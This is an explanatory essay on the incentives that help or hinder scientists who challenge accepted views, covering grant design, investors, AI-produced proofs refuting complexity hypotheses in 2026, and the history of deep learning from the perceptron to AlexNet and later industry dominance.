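The priority rule, which gives credit to whoever is first, however, gives scientists a reason to challenge the accepted view. If twenty equally good teams are racing to solve a problem that one of them is sure to solve, each has a 5% chance of winning. A scientist who works on an unpopular idea alone, with no rivals, does as well if the idea has a 5% chance of being right and would bring the same credit. Overturning a textbook position would usually bring more credit, which makes the gamble more attractive.

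A dissenter who is wrong may have nothing that anybody wants, whereas teams that lose a race can usually publish a partial result or a better method. A dissenter who is right gets credit only when other specialists accept the finding. According to *Science and prizes*, cautious prize committees wait until leading experts have endorsed a discovery, sometimes for so long that the discoverer has died.

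### When a field's leading scientist dies

Dissenters often suspect that a few eminent people hold back a whole field. The physicist Max Planck thought new truths win because their opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this idea on 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The study divided their work into 3,076 narrow subfields and compared each with similar subfields whose own eminent scientist was still alive.

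After a scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield. Everyone else published 8.6% more, which made up for the loss within five years. The increase was greatest for the most important work, with the number of papers among the most cited 1% rising by about 38%. Most of the additional authors were newcomers to the subfield. They cited more recent research, and most of the growth came from papers that did not cite the dead scientist.

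Few of the 452 scientists could have kept rivals out directly, since in their last five years only three sat on the NIH panels that judge grants and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they did not want to take on such a prominent person. The size of the increase supports this explanation. It was about 13% in subfields where the scientist had been cited more than the group's median, and only about 4%, which could be chance, in the others. Outsiders also seemed to hold back where the scientist's former co-authors sat on grant panels, but that estimate is imprecise.

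Planck claimed more than this evidence supports. The newcomers worked on the subfield's usual topics, and their papers did not generally overturn its accepted views. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier studies found little sign that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas. The deaths seem to have changed which approaches people tried, which matters for the direction of research even if the accepted views did not change. The data cover academic biomedicine, where small groups work in thousands of separate niches, so the pattern may not hold in fields where a few large teams do most of the work.

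### Grants that allow for failure

*Incentives and Creativity* examines how funding could make a gamble like Capecchi's less risky for university scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, supports biomedical scientists for five years at a time and usually renews the support at least once. It funds people rather than projects, so scientists can drop a failed idea and start another. The first review is lenient, and those who fail it get two more years of funding while they look for other support. By contrast, a standard NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a specified project and is hard to renew without results.

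Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with winners of early-career prizes who worked in the same fields and depended mainly on the NIH. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose records resembled those of the 73. The institute's scientists published 39% more papers than the prizewinners and 96% more in the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. One would expect more hits and more flops if they were taking bigger risks. The keywords on their papers were also newer and changed more after the appointment.

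When these scientists also applied to the NIH, its panels gave them worse scores than they gave the prizewinners, even though these scientists had better records. The panels may have disliked exploratory projects. Scientists with plenty of other funding may also have taken less care over their applications.

The institute did not choose people at random, so some of the difference may reflect its skill at spotting talent. Its scientists also had more money and prestige than the prizewinners. The institute looks for people who have already published a notable success, as judged by a jury of senior scientists, so it gives the freedom to fail mostly to people who have already satisfied their peers.

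The theory behind the comparison comes from *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011). An untested method usually looks worse than a familiar one at first. If people lose pay or their jobs over poor early results, they will stay with the familiar method. If pay never depends on results, they have little reason to work hard on either method. The best contract therefore carries no penalty for early failure and pays well for long-term success.

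InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* describes an experiment in which people ran a simulated lemonade stand. Those whose contract did not penalise early failure ended with the best location 80% of the time, compared with 60% for those on a fixed wage and 40% for those whose pay always depended on performance. The result fits the theory, although a game has much lower stakes than a scientific career.

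### One convinced backer is enough

Companies can offer contracts like this too. Manso suggests share options that managers cannot use for years, combined with a generous payment if they lose their job. *Incentives and Creativity* cites evidence that companies that deferred more of their research heads' pay produced more heavily cited patents, and that start-ups were more innovative when their investors tolerated failure. Neither finding proves cause and effect, since ambitious companies may choose such contracts and patient investors.

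A bigger difference from universities is how many people have to agree to fund an idea. Suppose only one expert in ten sees merit in an unorthodox idea. A panel of five that decides by majority has less than a 1% chance of funding it. If the author can visit twenty investors who judge independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 88%. Real panels usually average scores instead of counting votes, but one enthusiast can't raise an average much either.

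Having many separate funders helps the dissenter here, and it would help a university scientist in the same way. American biomedicine does not have many. In 2007 the NIH had a budget of $28.4 billion, compared with $6 billion for the National Science Foundation, which covers nearly all the sciences, and $147 million for the American Cancer Society. Employees of large companies also lack this advantage, since they may have to resign to seek funding elsewhere if their manager rejects an idea.

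An investor can profit from disagreeing with the accepted view. Suppose a start-up will be worth $100 million if its idea works and nothing if it doesn't. If most investors put the chance of success at 2%, they will pay no more than $2 million for the whole company. An investor who puts it at 10% thinks the company is worth $10 million and can buy it for a fifth of that. Once others are persuaded, the price rises. Rivals who accept the textbook view will not be working on the same idea, so the company may also get a long lead.

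This gives the investor a reason to keep quiet, whereas a university scientist must publish and convince specialists to get any credit. A company doesn't need the specialists' agreement if its product works. Customers will buy a longer-lasting battery whether or not chemists accept the theory behind it. A company can therefore be right for years before the textbooks are corrected. Some products still need experts' approval, though. A new drug, for example, has to satisfy expert regulators and then doctors.

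If the idea fails, the investor loses one investment out of many. The founder loses several years and perhaps some savings, but can usually get another job. An employee with the same idea risks less than a founder but gains less, because the company normally owns the patent.

### Existing products, deadlines and copying

A company that already sells a successful product has less to gain from a new one than a newcomer does. Economists call this the replacement effect, and it follows from Arrow's analysis. In the earlier example of a cost-cutting invention, a newcomer would earn 500 but a secure monopolist would gain only 275, because most of its new profit of 900 would replace what it already earned. Suppose the invention depends on a disputed idea that has a one-in-ten chance of being right and costs 40 to test. The newcomer would test it, since its expected gain is 50, but the monopolist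 would not, since its expected gain of 27.5 is less than the cost of the test.

Arrow's monopolist had no competitors. If it expected a rival to develop the invention, it would risk losing the whole market to someone who could charge less. It would then be choosing between a profit of 900 and none, which gives it more reason to invest than any newcomer has. But managers who trust the accepted view will not expect the rival to succeed. The replacement effect is therefore likely to be strongest for ideas that experts dismiss, such as an alternative to large language models at a company that makes its money from them.

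Wu and colleagues list a study that attributes part of the decline in disruption to companies deliberately preventing disruptive innovation. Another study on their list covered 12,554 mobile products and found that four manufacturers each had their most disruptive products in their first product lines. The replacement effect predicts this pattern, but a company's first products may also score as disruptive just because there were fewer earlier products for them to resemble.

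Deadlines also hinder dissent. Capecchi needed four years to produce good evidence, and a manager whose bonus depends on this year's results has little reason to wait that long. Venture capital funds, which invest in young companies, can wait longer, but they usually have to return their investors' money within about ten years. An idea that is several stages from a product may take longer than that to develop, even if it is right.

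Investors also copy one another. This can be sensible, because an investor who has turned down a start-up may have found a real fault in it. But copying removes the advantage of having many judges. If nineteen of the twenty investors in the earlier example follow the first, the chance of funding falls from 88% back to 10%. A start-up whose idea contradicts the textbook is especially at risk, because investors who can't judge the science themselves will probably ask the same few specialists who sit on grant panels.

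Companies do not publish the proposals they reject, so it is harder to tell how often they back dissenters in practice. Zhao and colleagues found that university work on language processing was more novel than company work, but this is weak evidence about who was willing to contradict the experts.

### Why some resistance is useful

Most challenges to the accepted view are wrong, and testing them costs money. Suppose that one challenge in a hundred is right, and that a panel funds eight in ten of the right ones and one in ten of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 challenges, it will fund 8 that are right and 99 that are wrong. A stricter panel might fund half of the right ones and one in a hundred of the wrong ones, or 5 right and about 10 wrong.

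The stricter panel misses three more good ideas but pays for 92 fewer projects. The lenient one is better only if a successful challenge is worth more than about 31 times the cost of a project. Some clearly are, such as Capecchi's, whose method scientists have used to study thousands of genes. But many true corrections to a textbook matter only to a few specialists, and the stricter panel would be right for those.

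Companies face similar odds. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that executives work through more than 3,000 ideas for each commercial success. Independent investors are a great help to good heterodox ideas, but they help bad ones just as much if they cannot tell the two apart.

*Scientific novelty beyond the experiment* similarly argues that conservatism in peer review can keep errors out of the literature but can also delay legitimate progress. Conservatism is most useful when it makes dissenters produce better evidence, and it does the most harm when it stops them from getting any. The reviewers who doubted Capecchi's idea in 1980 may have been reasonable, and they changed their minds when they saw the data, but those data would not have existed if he had taken their advice. Resistance is therefore much easier to justify in publication, where there are results to examine, than in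 funding. It is also easier to justify when rejected applicants can apply elsewhere.

### Proofs that a machine can check

The kind of evidence available affects how much a dissenter depends on other people's judgement. In October 2026, AI systems at two American companies refuted several unproven hypotheses that theoretical computer scientists had relied on for years in many published results.

The best known was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with *n* in the worst case. *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, a 2026 article in The New York Times, reports that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in work released on October 26. Anthropic posted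 its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). The new methods may still be slow, and the larger question of whether P equals NP remains open. But results that relied on the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard have lost that support.

Three weeks earlier, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) had refuted two more. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had assumed that no method could solve it fundamentally faster than in time proportional to *n*², and the paper lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, it lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995. In a note on the paper, Vassilevska Williams said that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which the two university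 researchers then simplified and strengthened.

Only a proof could show that the accepted view of the 3SUM question was wrong, because no practical test could have settled it. Even for a list of a billion numbers, the change in the exponent alone would save less than 2% of the time, and a more complicated method could easily add more than that.

*The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, describes how OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Nobody had to trust the company or wait for a sympathetic reviewer, and a professor who had assumed the hypothesis for twenty years could no more block the result than a student could. People still had to confirm that the formal statement correctly expressed the claim, but that is a much smaller job than checking a whole proof.

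Specialists then turned to explaining the result. Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct without making it easier to understand, and other researchers need to understand it before they can adapt its ideas to new problems. The experts whose accepted view had just been overturned were well placed to explain the proof, and they could earn credit for doing so.

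Machine checking helps a dissenter only once there is a proof. Before that, somebody has to fund an attempt that most experts expect to fail. AI may also make such attempts easier to fund. Anthropic says its model found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm on October 16 with no human input. An attempt like that takes computing time instead of years of somebody's career, so whoever orders it does not need much faith in the idea. But only Anthropic decides what its internal models work on, so a university scientist who doubted another hypothesis would still have to persuade the company.

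Most textbook positions are about the physical world, where no program can check the answer. The reviewers in 1980 could not have used a computer to determine whether new DNA would reach its matching sequence in a mammalian cell, and Capecchi needed four years of experiments to show that it could. Many engineering claims fall between those a program can check and those that need such experiments. If rivals have agreed on a test beforehand, a machine that does better on it is hard to dismiss, even for experts who think it should not work.

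## Early deep learning in universities and companies

Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, is a well-documented case of researchers who disputed a textbook position and turned out to be right. Universities, company laboratories, the American military and a Canadian charity all played a part, and several of them both helped and hindered the work at different times.

Deep learning is a method of training neural networks. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and sends out a signal that depends on the total. A network joins many neurons, usually in layers, so that the signals from one layer become the inputs of the next. A "deep" network has several layers. To read handwritten digits, for example, a network takes in the brightness of every pixel and gives ten outputs, one for each digit. Its weights start at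 random values. After each example, a training procedure changes them slightly to make the right answer more likely, and after enough examples the network can often read handwritten digits that were not among the examples. The network learns what a 7 looks like from the examples, whereas in symbolic AI, the rival approach for much of this history, programmers write down facts and rules and the computer reasons with them.

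### The perceptron and its critics

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, developed an early neural network called the perceptron in 1957. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, the US Office of Naval Research paid for the project and announced it with Rosenblatt at a 1958 press conference. The machine had 400 light sensors, and electric motors turned the dials that stored its weights. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of the weights could sort the examples correctly, the training procedure would find one in a finite number of steps.

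But for many tasks, no such setting exists. Take a neuron with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, that fires when its weighted total is greater than a threshold *t*. Suppose it should fire when exactly one input is 1, a function called exclusive-or. It must not fire when both inputs are 0, so *t* cannot be below zero. It must fire when either input alone is 1, so both weights must be greater than *t*. But then their sum is also greater than *t*, and the neuron wrongly fires when both inputs are 1.

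Adding a neuron between the inputs and the output solves the problem, if that neuron fires only when both inputs are on and then sends the output a strong negative signal. Without such additions, a single neuron can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, but only 1,882 of the 65,536 possible functions of four.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who both favoured symbolic AI, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of these limits. They proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights cannot determine whether the number of lit points in an image is odd, or whether a figure is in one piece, unless some of its detectors cover very large parts of the image. They proved nothing comparable about networks with more adjustable layers, and offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile".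 They called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem.

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) shows that specialists already knew the main limits of neural networks before the book appeared, though many readers took it as proof that the networks had no future. A 1961 review article used exclusive-or to explain these limits, and in 1962 Rosenblatt listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train several layers. Bernard Widrow said his group at Stanford University "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training them, and by the mid-1960s the group was moving to antennas and signal filters. A group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) turned to robots and symbolic AI when its neural-network funding ran out in 1966.

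Most of the field's main groups had therefore left before the book came out. Minsky and Papert made a similar point in 1988, when they wrote that work on perceptrons had already slowed for lack of new results. But Papert admitted that there had been "some hostility" behind their research, and that they had wanted to stop money and effort going into work they considered misleading. Their arguments had also been circulating for years by 1969, so they may have done more to discourage people than the book's date suggests.

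### Where the military money went

Rosenblatt, Minsky and Papert all worked at universities, but they had very different access to money. Olazaran cites the historian James Fleck's estimate that the US military's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) provided about 75% of American funding for AI in the ten years from 1964. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how ARPA concentrated its support on MIT, the Carnegie Institute of Technology and Stanford, and later SRI. One MIT project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI. The Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main backer, could offer projects about $40,000 or $50,000, according to Marvin Denicoff, who worked there.

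ARPA's money also paid for computers, which few other groups could afford. The neural-network researchers at SRI did not get a computer for their simulations until 1964. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before *Perceptrons* appeared, and thought this was because the work promised no large practical benefit. Defence agencies had begun to ask for such benefits in the mid-1960s, and from 1970 Congress required their research to have direct military relevance. Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons but had little funding left when he died in a boating accident in 1971.

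For the first ten to fifteen years, ARPA let the scientists it supported treat their research as almost unconnected with immediate applications. But one agency chose nearly all the people who had this freedom. Companies did not offer an alternative. Researchers at Bell Laboratories and IBM had helped launch AI in the 1950s, but an internal IBM report from about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for it.

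Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the common belief about what Minsky and Papert had shown resulted from symbolic AI's rise to power. This explains well why people read so much into a proof about single-layer networks. But Olazaran's method assumes from the start that technical superiority cannot explain why one side wins a scientific dispute. Widrow's account suggests a simpler explanation for much of the decline: nobody knew how to train a network with several adjustable layers.

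### A home in psychology

Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the revival of neural networks, began graduate work on AI at the University of Edinburgh in 1972. "People thought I was just completely crazy," he recalled in *Neural Net Worth*, a Communications of the ACM article about the 2018 Turing Award. He shared the award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton worked at four institutions between 1976 and 1986.

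One of them was the University of California, San Diego, where a group of psychologists and other scientists used neural networks as models of the mind. Hinton told the University of Toronto's news service that many psychologists believed in neural networks while computer scientists had become thoroughly disenchanted with them (Sorensen, 2019). AAU, an association of American research universities with an interest in praising federal research funding, credits the Department of Defense and two civilian agencies with supporting this work. If AAU is right, military money helped to revive an approach that military funders had earlier passed over.

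In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* on backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers. The method works backwards from the error at the output, using calculus to find how a small change in each weight would affect that error. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input of 1 by a weight of 2 and then by a weight of 3, giving 6 when the right answer is 5. The squared error is 1, and it would rise at a rate of 6 if the first weight increased and at a rate of 4 if the second did. Reducing each weight by a hundredth of its rate gives 1.94 and 2.96. The output is then 5.74, and the squared error falls to 0.55. Training a real network involves repeating this for all its weights over many examples.

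The 1986 paper made the method popular, but others had found it earlier. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, a history of the conflict between neural and symbolic AI, list versions by Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970, Paul Werbos in 1974 and LeCun in 1985.

### Reading cheques at Bell Laboratories

Companies gave neural networks their first big practical success. LeCun, a French computer scientist, spent a year with Hinton in Toronto and joined Bell Laboratories in 1988. The laboratory had started a department for this kind of research four years earlier, when its parent, AT&T, badly needed new products. Law (2023) explains in *Bell Labs and the ‘neural’ network, 1986–1996* that a 1982 agreement with the US government forced AT&T to give up its local telephone companies, and its assets fell from about $152 billion in 1983 to $34 billion in 1984. In return, AT&T won the right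 to sell computers, which made a machine that could read handwriting a sensible product for it to pursue.

The US Postal Service supplied thousands of images of digits from envelopes. In 1988 an early system misread 6% of them, while the researchers estimated that people misread 2.5%. LeCun then used backpropagation to train a network laid out much like the Neocognitron, which Kunihiko Fukushima had designed in 1980.

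In this layout, now called a convolutional network, the same small detector scans the whole image. A detector that covers 5 by 5 pixels needs 25 weights. It can be placed in 576 positions on a 28 by 28 pixel image, so a separate detector for each position would need 14,400 weights. Sharing one set of weights greatly reduces the training needed, and a network that has learned to find a stroke in one corner can find it anywhere in the image.

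By 1996 NCR, a bank-machine maker then owned by AT&T, was using the technology in its cheque readers. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) reported that their system read several million cheques a day. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes an estimate that it once handled more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States.

But the project "kind of disappeared on the day of its biggest success", LeCun says in MIT Technology Review's *Teaching machines to understand us*. While the team was celebrating the launch of the bank machines, AT&T announced that it would split up. According to LeCun's account, reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *ConvNets Patent by AT&T Bell Labs*, the researchers stayed with AT&T, the engineers went to a new company called Lucent, and the product team went to NCR. The patents also went to NCR, he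 says, although nobody there knew what a convolutional network was. LeCun gave up neural networks from 1996 to 2002 and worked on compressing images for the web.

The split explains why this team broke up, but not why others failed to continue its work, since the researchers had published their methods. According to Understanding AI, neural networks did badly when LeCun and others tried them on larger and more complex images. Digits were easier because the pictures were small, there were only ten possible answers, and the post office could supply examples. No comparable collection of labelled photographs existed, and computers of the time were too slow to train a network large enough to learn from one. Sceptics could accept that the cheque readers worked and still doubt that neural networks would be useful for other tasks.

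### The dispute over convexity

From the 1990s, critics had a more mathematical objection. Training is a search for the weights that give the smallest error, and the usual method is to take small steps that reduce it. This always leads to the best solution if the error is a convex function of the weights. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so the error halfway between any two settings of the weights is never greater than the average of the errors at those settings.

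Suppose instead that a model has a single weight *w* and that its error is *w*⁴ − 4*w*² + *w* + 6. Small downhill steps from *w* = 2 end near 1.35, where the error is about 3.4. Small downhill steps from *w* = −2 end near −1.47, where the error is about 0.6. Someone who tried only the first starting point would not know that a much better solution existed. The point near 1.35 where the first search gets stuck is called a local minimum.

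Training a network with several layers is not a convex problem. If two neurons in the same layer swap places, along with all their connections, the network gives the same answers as before. If the problem were convex, a network with weights halfway between these two versions would do at least as well as they do. But its two neurons would be identical, so it would in effect have one fewer neuron and would usually do worse.

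Support vector machines, a rival method that became popular after 1992, avoid this problem. They separate two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap, and finding that boundary is a convex optimisation problem. They also worked very well on small datasets. Company research contributed to the method too, as Bernhard Boser, who co-wrote the 1992 paper that introduced its modern form, had worked with LeCun on digit recognition at Bell Laboratories.

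The guarantee was only that a given support vector machine would reach the best solution available to it on its training examples. It did not show that a different kind of model would do worse on new examples, but reviewers still treated it as important. Cardon and colleagues interviewed French researchers who had taken part in the revival of neural networks. One remembered submitting papers for years and being told each time that the method was not convex. Another said that leading conferences rejected LeCun's work, and that colleagues had to make an effort to have lunch with him.

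The second researcher also gave a better reason for doubt. LeCun would announce that a ten-layer network did the same thing as a support vector machine, and people would ask what was new. The networks were no more accurate and were harder to use. Only about five laboratories in the world could get them to work, so they had little to offer anyone else.

In 2007, after a leading conference had turned down their papers, the neural-network researchers held their own meeting at a nearby hotel in Vancouver. In a talk called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?", LeCun presented results in which neural networks beat support vector machines, and argued that a theory that could not explain such results was the wrong theory. Later experience with larger networks supported this. LeCun told Communications of the ACM that networks barely big enough for their task could get stuck in bad local minima,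 but that this was rare in bigger ones. The critics were right that training was not guaranteed to find the best solution, but in practice a good one was enough.

Memories of these years probably exaggerate how isolated the group was. The claim that nobody could publish on neural networks until 2010 is too strong, since Cardon and colleagues' own citation counts show work on neural networks overtaking symbolic AI in the mid-1990s. *Between the Booms*, a historian's column in Communications of the ACM, adds that a leading 1995 textbook gave neural networks a chapter, whereas the AI textbooks of the 1980s had left them out. The hostility was worst at the main machine learning and computer vision conferences, where these researchers most needed to be heard.

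### A programme that kept the group together

By 2004 all three future prizewinners had university posts: Hinton in Toronto, Bengio in Montreal and LeCun at New York University. That year Hinton founded a programme at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that pays for scientists from different institutions to work together. CIFAR gets its money from Canadian governments, foundations, companies and private donors.

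The programme gave the group regular meetings. Hinton told Sorensen that the most useful ones were small and informal, because everyone could discuss unpublished ideas without first explaining the basics. Hinton also thought the programme would not have existed without two people at CIFAR: its head, Chaviva Hosek, who "got the point very quickly", and Mel Silverman, a professor of medicine who helped to draft the proposal. Neither was a specialist in machine learning, and a panel of specialists in 2004 might well have preferred support vector machines.

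It is hard to say how much difference the money made. *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'* (Farrow, 2019) repeats Hinton's remark that the programme was crucial, but Hinton founded it and Farrow was writing for CIFAR. Cardon and colleagues describe CIFAR as the group's only supporter in the lean years from 1995 to 2007, but this cannot be right for the first nine of those years, before the programme began. Universities were also paying the professors' salaries and training their students. Still, when so few laboratories know how to do something, the knowledge is easily lost, and regular meetings are a cheap way to preserve it.

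### Pictures, chips and speech

Fei-Fei Li assembled the data that neural networks needed, although she was hardly thinking about neural networks. Li, who became a computer science professor at Princeton University in 2007, wanted a collection of pictures covering every common kind of object. Her earlier collection had 9,000 images, and the new one, ImageNet, would have 14 million in nearly 22,000 categories. A mentor told Li that this was taking the idea "way too far", and most colleagues doubted that existing programs could make use of so many pictures.

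Li planned to find the images with Google's search engine and pay students to check them, but calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where companies and researchers pay people for small online tasks, cut the time to about two years, with three people looking at each picture. The project strained Li's research budget. When it was ready in 2009, the main computer vision conference accepted it as a poster rather than a talk.

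To attract attention, Li started an annual competition using a smaller version with 1,000 categories and 1.4 million images. Eleven teams entered in 2010 and fewer in 2011. Support vector machines won both times, with only slight improvements, and Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right.

Fast enough chips came from the games industry. Nvidia made graphics processors, which draw many parts of a picture at once. In 2006 it announced CUDA, software that let programmers use these chips for other calculations. Investors saw little demand for it, and by the end of 2008 Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70%. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, persisted with CUDA, which he intended for scientific computing. Backpropagation also consists of many small calculations that a chip can do at the same time. Cardon and colleagues cite a 2009 result in which graphics chips trained a neural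 network up to 70 times faster.

Speech recognition was among the first uses of deep learning. The field already had a tradition of learning from data, which IBM had started in the 1970s. Most AI researchers then thought a computer would need extensive knowledge of language and the world to understand speech. IBM's team relied on statistics instead, and trained its system partly on 100 million words of legal documents that the company had digitised while fighting antitrust cases. By 1984 the system could recognise a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe needed all night to process one sentence. IBM hoped speech recognition would help sell mainframes, so it had a commercial reason to back a method that specialists disliked.

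*Between the Booms* draws on a book by the journalist Cade Metz to describe the arrival of neural networks. In 2009 Hinton began a summer project at Microsoft, and within months he and two graduate students had matched a system the company had been developing for more than ten years. Another of Hinton's students took the method to Google, which soon put it on Android phones. The university supplied the method and the people who knew how to use it, and the companies put it into products within a few years. Both companies seem to have needed little persuading once they saw results.

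### The 2012 competition

In 2012 Hinton entered the ImageNet competition with two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. They trained a convolutional network, later called AlexNet, on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games. Each program in the competition could suggest five labels per picture, and its answer counted as correct if the right label was among them. By this measure, known as top-5 accuracy, AlexNet scored about 85%, compared with about 75% for the 2011 winner. There had been almost no progress in the previous two years.

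AlexNet used an existing design. LeCun's 1998 network for reading documents had seven layers and 60,000 weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million weights. The Toronto team added several improvements of its own, but the greatest differences were in size, data and speed. One researcher told Cardon and colleagues that when Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence that October, Li asked LeCun whether these models really differed from those of the 1980s, and LeCun said they were exactly the same.

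Some of the specialists who had spent ten years hand-designing methods for detecting edges and corners objected that nobody understood how the network reached its answers. But the specialists had already accepted the competition as a fair test.

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever then formed a company solely to sell it to a large technology firm. Google bought it within months for $44 million, or almost $15 million each. The basic methods were already public, so Google was mainly paying for the three researchers' ability to make them work. Hinton worked at Google for the next decade and kept a post in Toronto.

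### Four readings of the history

People have drawn four lessons from these events: that universities suppressed a correct idea, that universities protected it when companies would not, that companies had it working and let it lapse, and that sceptics were reasonable until there was enough data and chips were fast enough.

Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. Hinton, LeCun and Li have told their own stories, and a history of lonely persistence makes those who persisted look good. Researchers who gave up on neural networks, or who clung just as stubbornly to ideas that failed, have had less reason to write memoirs. The Turing Award also left out Fukushima, Werbos and Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group in Switzerland developed new kinds of network during the same years. Law points out that talk of artificial brains drew attention away from the postal workers and others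 whose labour the digit-reading systems depended on, and the same could be said of the people who labelled ImageNet.

The charge of suppression is partly true. University scientists wrote *Perceptrons* partly to stop rivals from getting money, and reviewers later rejected papers for a theoretical fault that mattered little in practice. Neglect may have done the most harm in the 1970s. Werbos described backpropagation twelve years before it became popular, and a larger field would probably have noticed sooner. But 1970s computers were so slow that an earlier start might have produced better digit readers but not an early AlexNet. Blaming "universities" is also too broad. A military agency made the most damaging decision of the 1960s, to put most of the money into a few symbolic AI groups, and psychologists at other universities kept working on neural networks.

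Universities protected neural network research from 2004 to 2012, when LeCun, Hinton and Bengio could work on it without a manager's permission. But they gave Hinton little protection in the 1970s, before he had a permanent post. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, a company was among the best places in the world to do this research, and it paid both LeCun and Bengio to do it. The university groups were also fortunate that their equipment was cheap, because academic freedom would not have been enough if the 2012 result had needed a machine costing millions of dollars.

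AT&T let the research lapse, though its machines went on reading cheques. The company can fairly be blamed for scattering a team that understood the method better than almost anyone. It is less clear that it lost the chance to develop modern AI, because LeCun would still have had no ImageNet or CUDA if he had stayed on the subject from 1996 to 2002. The episode shows how much research inside a company depends on decisions unrelated to its merits. AT&T closed the project even though it had not failed and no one had shown that the sceptics were right.

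The timing supports the sceptics, because neural networks gained their clear advantage only when they became about a thousand times larger. Hinton has said that more data and faster processors turned them from a curiosity into a practical tool. A young researcher who chose support vector machines in 2005 chose sensibly. Rejecting papers because the method was not convex was harder to defend, since experiments could have settled whether that mattered.

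The scepticism of the 2000s can also have caused only a limited delay, because the 2012 result came just three years after both CUDA (2006) and ImageNet (2009) were available. It came that quickly because a few people still knew how to train the networks. Neural networks succeeded when they did because the necessary chips and data had become available, but without the university groups and CIFAR's meetings there might have been nobody ready to use either.

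## How money, computing power and staff set the pace

In 2012 three people at the University of Toronto could lead the world in image recognition with two graphics cards made for video games. In 2025 companies alone produced 87 of the 95 AI models that the research group Epoch AI judged notable, and universities alone produced one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. The idea of training large neural networks on large amounts of data was public throughout, but developing it further came to require more money, machines and people than a university group can assemble.

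### How a company speeds up a line of research

A company that wants to speed up a promising line of research starts by raising capital. Selling shares can bring in a large sum at once, and investors rarely ask for a detailed plan of the experiments. A company with a profitable business can use its own income instead.

A company often buys equipment before it knows exactly which experiments it will run. Akcigit and colleagues give the example of Google Brain, a research team that Google set up in 2011. It trained neural networks on about 16,000 processors when most computer vision specialists still preferred other methods.

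A company also hires whole teams, including engineers to keep the machines running and people to prepare the data. If the people it wants already work together, it can buy their firm, as Google did with Hinton's three-person company.

Managers can then direct everyone toward one goal and later change it, while a university president who wanted a similar shift would have to persuade professors one at a time. At OpenAI, the amount of work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff who moved from other work, and the aftermath of a July incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

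Once a company has a product, its revenue pays for the next round of model development. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but that it still made an operating loss of $567 million. If each model earns three times what it cost, and all of that goes into the next one, the budget grows 27-fold in three rounds. The growth stops when customers no longer pay more for a better model, unless investors cover the difference.

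### Grants, theses and small groups

A professor with the same promising result writes a grant proposal. Most of a year can pass before any money arrives, and most proposals fail. A grant also pays a fixed amount for a fixed plan, so if the work goes much better than expected in the first year, the professor cannot spend ten times as much in the second.

This matters a lot when equipment improves quickly. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would grow almost 120-fold over a four-year grant, while a group that bought its computer at the start would still have the same machine.

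Doctoral students do much of the work in a university group, and each needs a thesis with an original contribution, so a professor can't easily put ten students on one piece of engineering. A student who spends two years making a training system reliable may have done the group's most useful work and still have no thesis. Students also leave after a few years, usually just when they have become good at the job.

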